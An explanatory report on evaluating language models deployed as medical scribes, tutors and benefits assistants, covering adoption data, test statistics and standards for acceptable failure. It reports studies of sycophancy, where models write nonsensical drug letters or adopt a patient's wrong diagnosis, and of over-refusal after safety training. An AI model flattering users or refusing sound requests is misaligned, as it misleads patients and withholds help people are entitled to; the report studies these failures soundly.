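# Keeping alignment evaluations current for language models in healthcare, education and public administration

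## Background: language models at work in clinics, classrooms and public offices

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, then on examples and ratings so that it answers questions and follows instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built on such models. Hospitals, schools and government departments now use them for work that people with professional duties used to do alone, such as writing up a consultation, explaining a fraction or pointing a claimant to the right benefit. An alignment evaluation tests whether a system used for such work behaves as the duties and limits of that work require. Keeping the evaluation current means making sure its result still holds for the system people use today.

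### The model and the deployed system

A hospital uses a language model as one part of a deployed system. The system also includes standing instructions from whoever built the product, documents that a search step fetches for each request, tools such as a link to the patient's record, a screen, and the people who read the output and act on it. Patients and pupils experience the behaviour of the whole system.

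GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for questions about public services, shows how much depends on the parts outside the model. A retrieval step first finds relevant pages on GOV.UK, the government's website, and the model then writes an answer from them. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the service matches questions to pages by meaning, then re-orders the matches using weights for different types of document, so that current and relevant guidance comes first. If those weights are wrong, even an excellent model will write a fluent answer from the wrong page. The team also built safeguards around the model. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that they stopped all 508 attempts to trick the assistant into an inappropriate reply during two public pilots, though this count can only include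 attempts that somebody recognised.

GOV.UK Chat has also changed models. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reports that it began on the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Anthropic's Claude. Accuracy rose from 76% to 90% across the two pilots. A summary of The Register's *GOV.UK chatbot gets smarter but slower as LLMs improve* credits both newer models and the team's data work, and adds that the average answer by then took 10.7 seconds, which users found too slow. The accuracy figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the team's work. A score for Claude alone would not have predicted either figure or the response time.

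Older medical software was easier to test because it did one thing. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google staff, contrasts a program that can only find lung cancer on a scan with a general model that may be used for hundreds or thousands of different tasks. The paper therefore separates testing the base model from testing a product and from monitoring after release. Each product test starts from a particular user with a particular goal.

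### Three examples: a scribe, a tutor and a benefits assistant

An ambient scribe drafts the doctor's note. In the Cleveland Clinic rollout described in *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, the tool records the conversation with consent, a language model turns the recording into a formatted draft in the electronic health record, and the clinician reviews, edits and signs it. The glossary in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, which covers an English rollout, also includes the steps before the language model, such as capturing sound with microphones, detecting speech and separating one speaker from another. A false statement in a note may therefore have begun as a mistake about who was talking. KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist* reports that Jeannine Urban,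 a patient in Pennsylvania, found the draft very thorough when her doctor showed it to her at the end of a 30-minute visit. Patients can check what they said much more easily than whether the plan leaves out a test the doctor should have ordered.

A language model used as a mathematics tutor gives pupils hints, checks their steps or explains methods so that they can do the next problem alone. The same model can also give them the solution. In a survey of 3,000 American secondary pupils by the non-profit Britebound, 61% of those who used AI for schoolwork used it to find answers to homework problems, and 51% used it to have difficult concepts explained (Langreo and Baker, *How Teens Are Using AI*, 2026). Whether a pupil gets a hint or an answer depends largely on the model's instructions and on what the pupil asks for.

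A benefits assistant answers questions from official guidance. Cummings (2026), in *GOV.UK app*, quotes a real question to GOV.UK Chat: "is there financial help for someone who is unable to work?" DSIT, the British department responsible for technology, describes the tool in its official record, *GOV.UK Chat*, as combining several pieces of guidance into one answer and making no decisions for the user. But someone who reads that she has no entitlement may never apply. Correct answers can mislead too. The consumer organisation Which? asked the assistant whether a person starts paying tax on earnings of £12,570 a year. The assistant correctly answered no, since tax starts just above that sum, but Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* points out that the reply could confuse someone trying to work out when deductions will begin.

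### How widely people use them

American hospitals have adopted these tools quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a survey that 2,203 hospitals answered between April and October 2025. About 77% used generative AI, which writes text or makes images, up from 32% a year earlier; 73% had ambient documentation and 32% had a chatbot for patients.

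Few doctors may use an AI scribe even after their hospital has bought one. Among 8,581 clinicians at five American academic institutions, 21% had adopted one, according to HealthDay's *AI Scribe Use Modestly Reduces Clinical Documentation Time* (2026). The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of physicians use at least one AI application in their practice, but only 28% use one for visit notes, charts or billing codes. (The association's headline figure of 81% also counts the 9% who weren't sure what their practice offered.) Use was lower in Britain in August 2025, when 14% of the 1,003 general practitioners in *Ambient AI in primary care* used a scribe. Of those 141 users, 32% said errors occurred often or always. They considered most of the errors minor, but 14% of users reported frequent errors with significant or critical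 implications.

According to EdexLive's *AI use among school students rises, but higher-income families are pulling ahead*, the research organisation RAND found that 49% of American teenagers used AI for homework in May 2026, up from 40% a year before. Langreo and Baker report that a survey for Common Sense Media that same spring put use for schoolwork at 70%. Schoolwork is a wider category than homework and the two surveys covered slightly different ages, so both figures may be right. A gap by family income has also opened. In RAND's *Higher-Income Parents More Likely to Use AI* (2026), 57% of teenagers in families earning $150,000 or more used AI for homework, against 43% in families earning under $50,000. A year earlier, both groups were at about 39%.

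Education Week's *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (2026) reports that 62% of teachers use AI tools in the classroom, nearly the same as in 2025. It also cites a RAND survey in which use for mathematics teaching rose from 45% to 74%. Much of pupils' own use happens where no teacher is watching. In a national poll, a little more than half of teachers said their pupils didn't use AI in class at all, according to Texas Public Radio's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026). Prothero found in *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills* (2026) that pupils choose general chatbots far more often than products designed for tutoring, so many children are using a chatbot as a tutor that no school has selected or set up.

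The figures for public administration come from single services and are much smaller. Hargrove (2026), in *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, reports that more than 7,800 people asked GOV.UK Chat more than 15,000 questions in the seven weeks after its unannounced release in March 2026, with benefits among the most popular topics. The app that contains it had 563,000 registered users, according to Civil Service World's report on the launch, so a little over 1% of them had tried the assistant before any publicity. The United States opened a similar service, America.gov, in September. It uses more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits and eligibility but cannot yet file an application, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026).

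### Who can see and who can change what

Six parties have a hand in a deployed system or live with its results. For the scribe, their positions are roughly these:

| Party | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | How it trained the model; its own test results | The model, and how long each version stays available |
| Vendor of the scribe | The product's instructions and software; patterns across customers, if contracts allow | The instructions, the interface, the choice of model |
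| Hospital | Local use, complaints, patients' records | Who may use the scribe and for which visits; whether to switch it off |
| Regulator | What companies submit or the law makes them disclose | The conditions for sale or use |
| Doctor | The consultation and the draft | The note, before signing it |
| Patient | Her own visit; the note, if she gets access to it | Little: she can refuse the recording or ask for a correction |

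Hospitals and doctors are best placed to judge whether a note is right, but they know the least about why the model wrote it that way. Regulators may not know any more. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, had approved more than 1,500 devices containing AI by September 2026, but none that used generative AI, the trade publication MedTech Dive reported that month. A lawyer who advises device makers told the publication that most companies keep to administrative tools that don't trigger device rules. When a device does contain another company's model, the device maker and the FDA may both lack information about how that model works. In August the agency proposed "master files", which would let a model's developer voluntarily give it this information in confidence, but hospitals still wouldn't see it.

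Suppliers mostly control how these tools change. Of the hospitals that used generative AI, 85% had tools from outside vendors, 61% had tools from the supplier of their health record system, and 29% had their own. Richwine and colleagues think the hospitals' own tools are mostly adjusted commercial models. Three products made up over 80% of AI installations among hospitals using Epic, the market-leading record system, according to TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools*. An update from one vendor can therefore change the clinical notes at many hospitals at once.

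The six parties aren't always separate bodies. For GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service is both vendor and deploying organisation. According to the *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*, the Service filters and refreshes the pages the assistant can search, and sends extracts with each question to an Anthropic-trained model in cloud accounts that the Service controls. It can change the retrieval step itself but depends on Anthropic for the model. Usually no professional checks the answer before the citizen reads it. *About GOV.UK Chat* warns that AI tools can hallucinate, or confidently give false information, and asks users to check the linked guidance. The last check is therefore left to users who came because they didn't know the rules. When a pupil uses a chatbot at home, there is no deploying organisation.

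It isn't settled who should monitor these products. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers track changes in a product's performance and that the organisations adopting it take responsibility for its safety in use. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should supply products that keep working well, but that in her experience this is "not always happening".

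### Reading a test result

Much of the evidence about models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that anyone can use to score a model. In medicine, the tasks are often multiple-choice exam questions. Benchmarks are cheap to run and make models easy to compare. But test questions can end up in the training data, and a high score may then be partly due to memorization. Exam questions are also not much like what a worried patient types. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues consider such tests a necessary start but insufficient evidence of how a model performs in real use.

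Suppose a hospital buys a second program to check its scribe. The checker compares each draft with the recording and flags any that leave out something important. To find out how well the checker works, doctors read 200 drafts themselves (the numbers in this example are invented).

| | Doctors found an omission | Doctors found none | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Checker flagged the draft | 16 | 18 | 34 |
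| Checker did not flag it | 4 | 162 | 166 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of faulty drafts that the checker flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of sound drafts that it leaves alone, here 162 of 180, or 90%. The other 18 sound drafts are false alarms, so for more than half of the 34 flags, a doctor looks for an omission that isn't there. The checker agrees with the doctors on 178 of the 200 drafts, an accuracy of 89%. A checker that never flagged anything would agree with them on 180, an accuracy of 90%.

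Twenty faulty drafts is also a very small sample, and another twenty might have given a different result. A confidence interval shows how much uncertainty this kind of chance creates. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that, over many repeated samples, would capture the true value about 95 times in 100. For 16 out of 20, it runs from about 58% to 92% by Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions. For 160 out of 200, which is also 80%, it narrows to between 74% and 85%. Real studies of scribes can be even smaller. In *AI-Powered Ambient Scribe Technology Experiences Among Emergency Physicians*, 9 of 14 doctors (64%) were satisfied with the tool, and the interval for the true share runs from 39% to 84%.

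In a clinic where only 2% of drafts have an omission, the checker, with the same sensitivity and specificity as before, will flag 16 out of 1,000 drafts correctly and 98 incorrectly. The doctors may well stop reading its flags.

An evaluation tests one version of a system on one set of cases against one standard, and each of these can change. The version changes when a vendor rewrites the instructions or swaps the model, as happened with GOV.UK Chat. The cases change when different people start using the system or bring it different problems. The standard changes when a professional body revises a guideline or a legislature alters the rules for a benefit. After any of these changes, the old score may still be right, but somebody has to check, and research offers little guidance on how. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases through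 February 2026 for empirical work on clinical AI after its development. They included 18 studies and reports, only some of which followed a system in live use.

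## What it means for a system to be aligned with its role

To check whether an old score still holds, people first need to know what it measured. In AI research, "alignment" often means fitting a model's behaviour to general aims, typically being helpful, harmless and honest. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* describes how training towards these aims can go wrong when a model treats the user as always right. If a user states that 1 + 1 = 956446, the model gets much worse at simple arithmetic. General aims also don't specify what a particular job requires. For example, a full worked solution is helpful to a parent checking homework, but not to the child who is supposed to do it.

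A deployed system is aligned with its role to the extent that it carries out the role's duties and stays within the role's limits in the situations the role involves, even when a user asks for something else. This definition covers only behaviour, not what the model wants or understands. It applies to the whole deployed system, including the instructions and interface, so a hospital may be able to fix a misaligned AI scribe by changing either of those.

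An AI medical scribe's duty is to record what the patient and doctor said, found and decided, so that the next clinician can rely on the note. It should not add findings of its own. Suppose a doctor asks it to add a normal heart examination, but the recording contains no sign of one. Refusing outright would be wrong, because the doctor may have listened to the heart without saying so. But if the scribe adds the finding without marking its source, later readers may assume the recording supports it. A sensible design would add the finding and mark it as the doctor's own entry.

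Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) come close to this definition in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, which lists "alignment with professional standards and values" among the things hospitals should monitor, separately from the quality of a model's reasoning and how current its knowledge is. There is also some evidence that a model's role changes its behaviour. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that tailoring a model to its user made it challenge the user's assumptions more when it acted as an adviser, but give up its position more often when it acted as a social peer. Testing a model in one role therefore can't replace testing it in another.

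### Accuracy, legality, satisfaction and benefit

Accuracy is a duty in almost every role, but an accurate answer can still go beyond the role's limits. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues give the example of a reply whose precise, correct details could help someone harm themselves. A benefits assistant that correctly explains the side effects of a claimant's medicine has also exceeded its role, though less dangerously. A correct answer can also cite evidence that a professional would not accept. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 matched or beat senior trainees on an orthopaedic exam, yet a third of its references were invented or misrepresented, even where the answer was correct.

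Obeying the law isn't enough either. A benefits assistant may break no law by answering exactly the question a claimant asked and leaving out the deadline she is about to miss. Conversely, a scribe may produce a faultless note from a recording that the clinic had no lawful basis to make. (Some failures are both at once, such as a city chatbot's wrong advice about what the law allows.)

User satisfaction can be a misleading measure of whether a system is aligned with its role. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* discusses a patient who asks whether touching a door handle could have given him HIV. A model may list unlikely routes of infection in soothing language, and he may feel better. But the reply accommodates his fear, while his treatment depends on showing him that what he fears doesn't happen. This is a clinical argument, not an experimental result,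 but the general problem is familiar. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users, an incident that Simon Willison called "an AI personality bug".

Benefit is harder to separate from alignment, because jobs exist to do people good. But a system can do its job without benefiting anyone. An AI scribe that accurately records a doctor's mistaken plan has done its job, even though the patient may come to harm. If the scribe had silently replaced the plan with a better one, the patient might have benefited, but nobody could then trust its notes as a record of what the doctor decided. Similarly, an AI tutor can follow its instructions without improving learning, and some pupils may do worse once they no longer have it.

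### The behaviours to test

An evaluation turns the definition into behaviours that testers can observe. The five below matter in all three example roles, but the right conduct differs by role.

| Behaviour | Scribe | Mathematics tutor | Benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing false premises | Leaves an examination blank if nothing supports it, even when the template expects one | Points out that ½ + ⅓ isn't ⅖ before helping with the next step | Corrects a claimant who assumes that savings never count |
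| Escalating emergencies | Alerts the doctor to chest pain that the plan doesn't address | Directs a pupil who mentions self-harm to someone who can help now | Gives a person with no food tonight a route to urgent help |
| Stating uncertainty | Marks a dose that the microphone didn't catch | Admits that a pupil's step is unreadable | Says when the guidance doesn't settle the case |
| Staying within scope | Adds no diagnosis of its own | Gives a hint before a solution | Explains the rules without deciding the claim |
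| Treating similar people alike | Records pain as fully for a patient with a strong accent | Gives equally good hints to a pupil who writes poor English | Gives the same answer to a plain question and a formal one |

These behaviours can conflict. A scribe that alerts the doctor to untreated chest pain is starting to give clinical advice, which may be outside its scope. Somebody has to decide what the scribe is for, because testers can't settle that by measuring more carefully.

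Evaluations need to test separately how well a model states uncertainty, because a model can describe the evidence well and still draw too strong a conclusion. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, GPT-5 was asked whether a shoulder operation helps people with muscular dystrophy. It acknowledged that no randomised trials existed but answered "yes", when the correct label was "no evidence". It also sometimes confused treatments shown not to work with those that lacked good evidence either way.

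Researchers test whether a system treats similar people alike by keeping the case the same and changing who asks or how. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* did this for 67 patients with unruptured brain aneurysms, presenting each case to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in four versions that varied the speaker's perspective and emotional tone. The recommendations changed between versions, in different ways for each model. Claude didn't change its preferred treatment when the patient was anxious about being treated, but it hedged in 19.4% of cases. None of the four versions consistently brought a model closer to the specialists' view.

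### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested for it in *When helpfulness backfires*, using 50 pairs of brand and generic drug names, from very common drugs to rarer ones. For each pair, they told a model that the brand-name drug had new side effects and asked for a persuasive letter advising people to take the generic version instead. The request makes no sense because both names refer to the same drug. Tylenol, for example, is a brand of acetaminophen (paracetamol), so one can't be safer than the other. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3. All five had matched brand and generic names almost perfectly in earlier work, so a lack of knowledge about the names doesn't explain the results.

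Each of the three GPT models wrote all 50 letters. The smaller Llama model wrote 47 and the larger one 29. When the researchers told the models they could refuse, GPT-4 refused 32 requests and GPT-4o 31, while the Llama models barely changed. When the researchers also told the models to recall how the two names were related, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each refused 47 times and gave the right reason. The larger Llama refused 46 times. The smaller Llama also refused far more often, but in 33 cases it refused without explaining what was wrong, so a patient would not have learned about the mistake.

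Further training helped more. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini and the smaller Llama on 300 examples of good refusals, then tried them on cancer drugs that hadn't appeared in the training. Refusals rose from 12 to 100 out of 100 for GPT-4o mini and from 30 to 99 for Llama. The cost appeared when the researchers gave the retrained models 20 reasonable requests, some of them about real drug recalls. GPT-4o mini carried out 15 and Llama only 12. The paper concludes that the training did not cause over-refusal, and the models did explain themselves when they declined. But a hospital would hardly accept a tool that turned down eight of every 20 sound requests. (With so few requests, the true rate of compliance for Llama could plausibly lie anywhere between 39% and 78%.)

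These models date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the drug-name test on 2026 models. The closest later study tests whether a patient can talk a model out of its diagnosis. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,391 medical cases. A simulated patient then insisted on one wrong belief for three turns, without adding symptoms or other evidence. The belief could be a plausible alternative diagnosis, an unrelated disease, a problem in the wrong organ or a made-up disease.

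On average, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. The two current consumer models did better than the rest. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a plausible wrong diagnosis in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. They adopted an invented disease in 0% and 2.8%, respectively. But when the patient pressed a plausible wrong diagnosis, Sonnet 5 changed its leading diagnosis in 29.5% of conversations and Luna in 41.5%, often to one that neither the patient nor the model had proposed earlier. Both lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on the exam-style cases. Across all nine models, the leading diagnosis changed 65% of the time when the patient expressed doubt without naming a disease. A test that counts only agreement with the patient will therefore miss much of the harm to the model's diagnoses.

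*Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge*, a May 2026 preprint, reports a lower figure. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, gave in to the user in 7.1% of responses. The two percentages aren't comparable, because these models were stronger on average and all of them had begun with the correct treatment in the cases used. The rate varied by persona, from 1.7% for one to 19.3% for a medical student. Newer models seem to resist obvious nonsense far better than those Chen and colleagues tested, but they still give in under ordinary pressure.

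### The same model with a person using it

A model can also have the right answer but fail to convey it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised study with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

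When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming a condition. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) were 1.76 times as high.

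In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out important details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but usually among wrong suggestions, and participants were poor at picking out the right one. A doctor would ask about the missing symptoms. A system whose role is to advise the public also has a duty to ask, and a test that supplies the whole case at the start can't detect a failure to do so.

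One pair of conversations showed failures in both handling emergencies and treating users equally. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but while one was correctly advised to seek emergency care, the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues collected their data in autumn 2024 from participants acting out symptoms they didn't have. Newer models may ask better questions, but only another study with real people can show whether they do. Language models playing patients are a poor substitute. When the researchers used them in place of the participants, the models named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on that task were unrelated to those of real users in the same scenarios. This is also a reason to treat the exact percentages from Manoranjan and colleagues with caution, since their patient was a language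 model too.

### Is this just quality assurance?

A hospital's quality department might wonder why it needs a new word for any of this. The objection has four premises:

1. A hospital can write down every duty and limit of a role as a requirement.
2. Quality assurance consists of setting requirements, measuring whether a product or service meets them, and correcting it when it doesn't.
3. Evaluating alignment with a role consists of the same steps, applied to the same requirements.
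4. A second name for an existing practice adds nothing to it.

If all four are true, "alignment" adds nothing to quality assurance. Research on medical AI lends this objection some support. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues compare monitoring medical AI to routine quality control for imaging equipment and to hospitals' regular reviews of clinicians. Kellogg and colleagues expect specialists in quality assurance and statistical quality control to help set the thresholds for detecting errors.

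A quality check compares a system with targets that somebody has chosen. Those targets stand in for the purpose of the job, and people tend to choose things they can count. If the targets leave out a duty, or serve the buyer's purpose at the patient's expense, a system can meet them all while serving the wrong aim, so passing the check doesn't show that it does its job.

Checking whether the targets fit the purpose is part of a good quality manager's work. But premise 1 is still too strong for language models, because nobody can list in advance everything users will ask. Chen and colleagues' reminder about drug names, for example, worked on the stronger models, but someone had to foresee which fact each foolish request would contradict. A hospital cannot do that for every request, so it needs a statement of the model's job that testers can use to judge requests nobody foresaw.

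If an AI scribe's draft leaves out a penicillin allergy that the patient mentioned, any competent quality programme would treat the omission as a defect, count how often it happens and get the vendor to fix it. Calling the scribe misaligned adds nothing, and the same is probably true for most of its errors.

Suppose the hospital sets four targets: every statement in the note is true, the draft arrives within a minute, doctors make few edits, and doctors are satisfied. The vendor then adjusts the instructions so that notes give prominence to whatever supports a higher bill. The scribe still meets all four targets, but it now serves billing better than care. The patient's main worry has moved to the last line, where the next clinician may miss it. The quality department can add a fifth target for whether the next clinician finds what she needs, and its usual methods will then catch the problem.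 But to see that this target was missing, the department had to look beyond the first four and ask what a clinical note is for. A hospital's finance office and its patients may answer that question differently.

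## Acceptable failure, and who decides it

Doctors and software will both write some bad clinical notes, even when everyone agrees on what a note is for. An acceptable failure is a kind and rate of failure that a named authority has agreed in advance to tolerate under stated conditions. The agreement has to come first because, after a failure, the people responsible have an incentive to call it tolerable.

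"An error rate of 1%" is too vague to define which failures a hospital will accept. The hospital has to name the kind of failure, because an AI scribe that leaves a penicillin allergy out of a note does different harm from one that invents an allergy. The omission could lead to anything from a rash to a fatal reaction. The limit on its frequency also needs a denominator. If one patient in ten has an allergy, a limit of one omission per 1,000 allergic patients is ten times as strict as one per 1,000 notes. The chance that someone catches the mistake depends on the rest of the system, such as whether a pharmacist checks a separate allergy list. Whether the mistake can be reversed depends partly on timing, since a doctor can easily correct the note until somebody prescribes from it. The patient bears the harm, while the doctor and the hospital get most of the time saved.

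A failure can be mild in one of these respects and still deserve a strict limit. Nobody dies when a benefits assistant wrongly discourages a claimant from applying, but no official sees the mistake. A department could reasonably set a stricter limit on that failure than a hospital sets on a dangerous dose that a pharmacist almost always stops. Repetition can also make a failure more severe. A tutor that gives away one answer does almost no harm, but one that does so every evening may leave the pupil unable to work alone. The evidence required for a change should vary too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) argues that it should grow with the change's plausible harm, the number of patients it reaches and the difficulty of undoing it.

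### Four standards

One standard for acceptable failure is that a new system must do no worse than current practice. No study can prove that two failure rates are exactly equal, so researchers choose a non-inferiority margin before they start, which is the largest worsening they would still tolerate. Suppose, for simplicity, that nurses on a telephone line are known to miss exactly 5% of emergencies, and the margin is 2 percentage points. A new system passes only if the whole confidence interval for its miss rate lies below 7%. An estimate of 5.5% passes if its interval runs from 4.5% to 6.7%, but fails if a smaller study gives an interval from 3% to 9%.

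*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial, MASAI, that used this standard. The trial compared AI-supported reading of mammograms (breast X-rays) with the usual double reading in about 106,000 women. Cancers surfaced between screening rounds in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 without, a ratio of 0.88 with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore couldn't rule out a rate 18% higher with AI support. The conclusion that AI support was "non-inferior" depends on somebody having decided that an 18% increase would be tolerable.

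This standard also carries over any flaws in current practice. If the comparator is always the previous version, small losses add up. Five updates that each raise the miss rate by one percentage point take it from 5% to 10%, though none exceeds the margin.

**An absolute ceiling.** A hospital could instead allow at most one missing allergy per 1,000 notes, however often doctors omit them now. This keeps poor current practice from excusing a poor system, but the hospital may reject a system that is much better than what its patients have now. Low ceilings also take a lot of reviewing to test. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, reviewers would need to read about 3,000 notes and find no omissions.

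Some failures, such as giving a suicidal pupil a method, seem too bad to allow at any rate. A list of these failures works well as an instruction to stop the system after one confirmed case until somebody has found the cause. It is a poor claim about performance, because no finite test can show that something will never happen. The list becomes absurd when the only way to avoid a failure is to give up the job, as when a triage line that must never miss an emergency has to send every caller to hospital.

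**Risk as low as reasonably practicable.** This standard, usually shortened to ALARP, comes from British workplace safety law and a 1949 case, Edwards v National Coal Board. MOD's *SMP07. Risk and ALARP Evaluation* (2021), a British defence manual, describes it as weighing a risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it. The comparison is deliberately weighted towards safety. Under the judgment quoted in UKOPA's *Cost Benefit GPG January 2019 Edition 1* (2019), a guide for pipeline operators, the responsible party may stop reducing a risk only if it can prove "a gross disproportion" between the sacrifice and the risk it would remove. It may include in the comparison any new risk that a precaution would create.

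In England this idea applies to health software through two national standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products. Safehand's *ALARP in digital health* (2018), by a consultant in this field, points out that ALARP appears in the guidance to the standards but not in the specifications. It adds that a fix may be necessary even if it is awkward or missing from the product's roadmap, and that an organisation can't use a lack of money as an excuse.

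The current versions, 4.2 and 3.2, both date from 2018. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health bodies must "have regard to" them, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Recent legislation allows future versions to bind both health bodies and IT suppliers. NHS England is reviewing the standards partly because they don't adequately cover AI, and NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management* gave 11 September 2026 as the closing date for its consultation. Another gap is that the standards assess risk only to patients, as NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains, so an hour spent correcting a scribe's output every evening counts only if it endangers a patient.

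A system can pass one of these standards and fail another. Suppose a scribe omits allergies no more often than doctors who type their own notes, but a cheap on-screen reminder would halve the omissions. The scribe is no worse than current practice, but the risk is higher than it needs to be, so the vendor should add the reminder. ALARP also has the advantage that its standard can rise over time. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, notes that new technology may make a higher standard reasonably practicable. A scribe that was acceptable in 2024 may therefore be unacceptable now, even if it hasn't changed.

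### A triage line with two settings

Suppose a telephone service uses a language model to decide which callers need emergency care. Of every 1,000 callers, 20 have an emergency. The service can run the model at either of two settings (all figures are invented). Setting A has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. Setting B is more cautious, with a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 70%.

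| Per 1,000 callers | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Emergencies missed | 1 | 0.2 |
| Callers sent to hospital needlessly | 98 | 294 |
| Accuracy | 90.1% | 70.6% |
| Sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Share of reassured callers who have no emergency | 99.89% | 99.97% |

Compared with setting A, setting B avoids 0.8 misses but adds 196 needless referrals, or 245 for each miss avoided. If M is the harm of one missed emergency and N is the harm of one needless referral, the expected harm is M + 98N under setting A and 0.2M + 294N under setting B. Setting B therefore does less harm only if M is more than 245 times N.

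Each statistic in the table has an answer to that question built in, so choosing a statistic means choosing M and N without discussing them. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, so it treats a missed heart attack as no worse than a wasted trip. Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) gives equal weight to the two groups of callers. Since there are 49 times as many callers without an emergency as with one, this amounts to setting M at 49 times N. Both measures favour A. The share of reassured callers who are safe favours B, but it ignores needless referrals.

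Health economists try to measure such harms on a common scale, often with surveys in which members of the public compare states of health. That can narrow the range of sensible answers. But even with survey results, someone still has to decide whether a delay for a stranger in the hospital queue counts as much as harm to the caller. ALARP doesn't give a number either, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever prefers A. They would have to show that 245 referrals are grossly disproportionate to one missed emergency, perhaps because crowding would endanger other patients.

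The number of needless referrals per miss avoided also depends on how many callers have an emergency. For the same two settings, it is 995 if five in 1,000 callers have one and 45 if 100 in 1,000 do. A service that chose B during a winter of serious illness may therefore have good reason to switch in summer, even though the system's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

Radiology faces this problem in practice. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, describe systems that clear normal X-rays without a radiologist. When tuned for this purpose, the systems reached sensitivities above 99% in some studies, with specificities between 28% and 67%. Out of 1,000 normal X-rays, such a system would send between 330 and 720 to a radiologist, instead of all 1,000. A false alarm is much less serious here than on the telephone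 line, though Nash and colleagues warn that it may bias the radiologist and lead to unnecessary investigations. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI also considers how to weigh under-escalation against over-escalation, but it doesn't commit the agency to an approach.

### Harm in medical advice

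Anyone who wants to score advice by the harm it could do has to assign numbers to M and N. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, did so for a benchmark of medical consultations. They developed 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, from 4,356 written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Across the cases, they listed 4,249 actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1, meaning that doing it could cause severe harm, to 9, meaning that leaving it out could. Every model did worse on the benchmark's 1,000 variants of the cases, which add or alter details that shouldn't affect the right advice.

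The main analysis in the 2026 revision covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. An automated judge compared their advice with the ratings. Advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the four clinical tools did best. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

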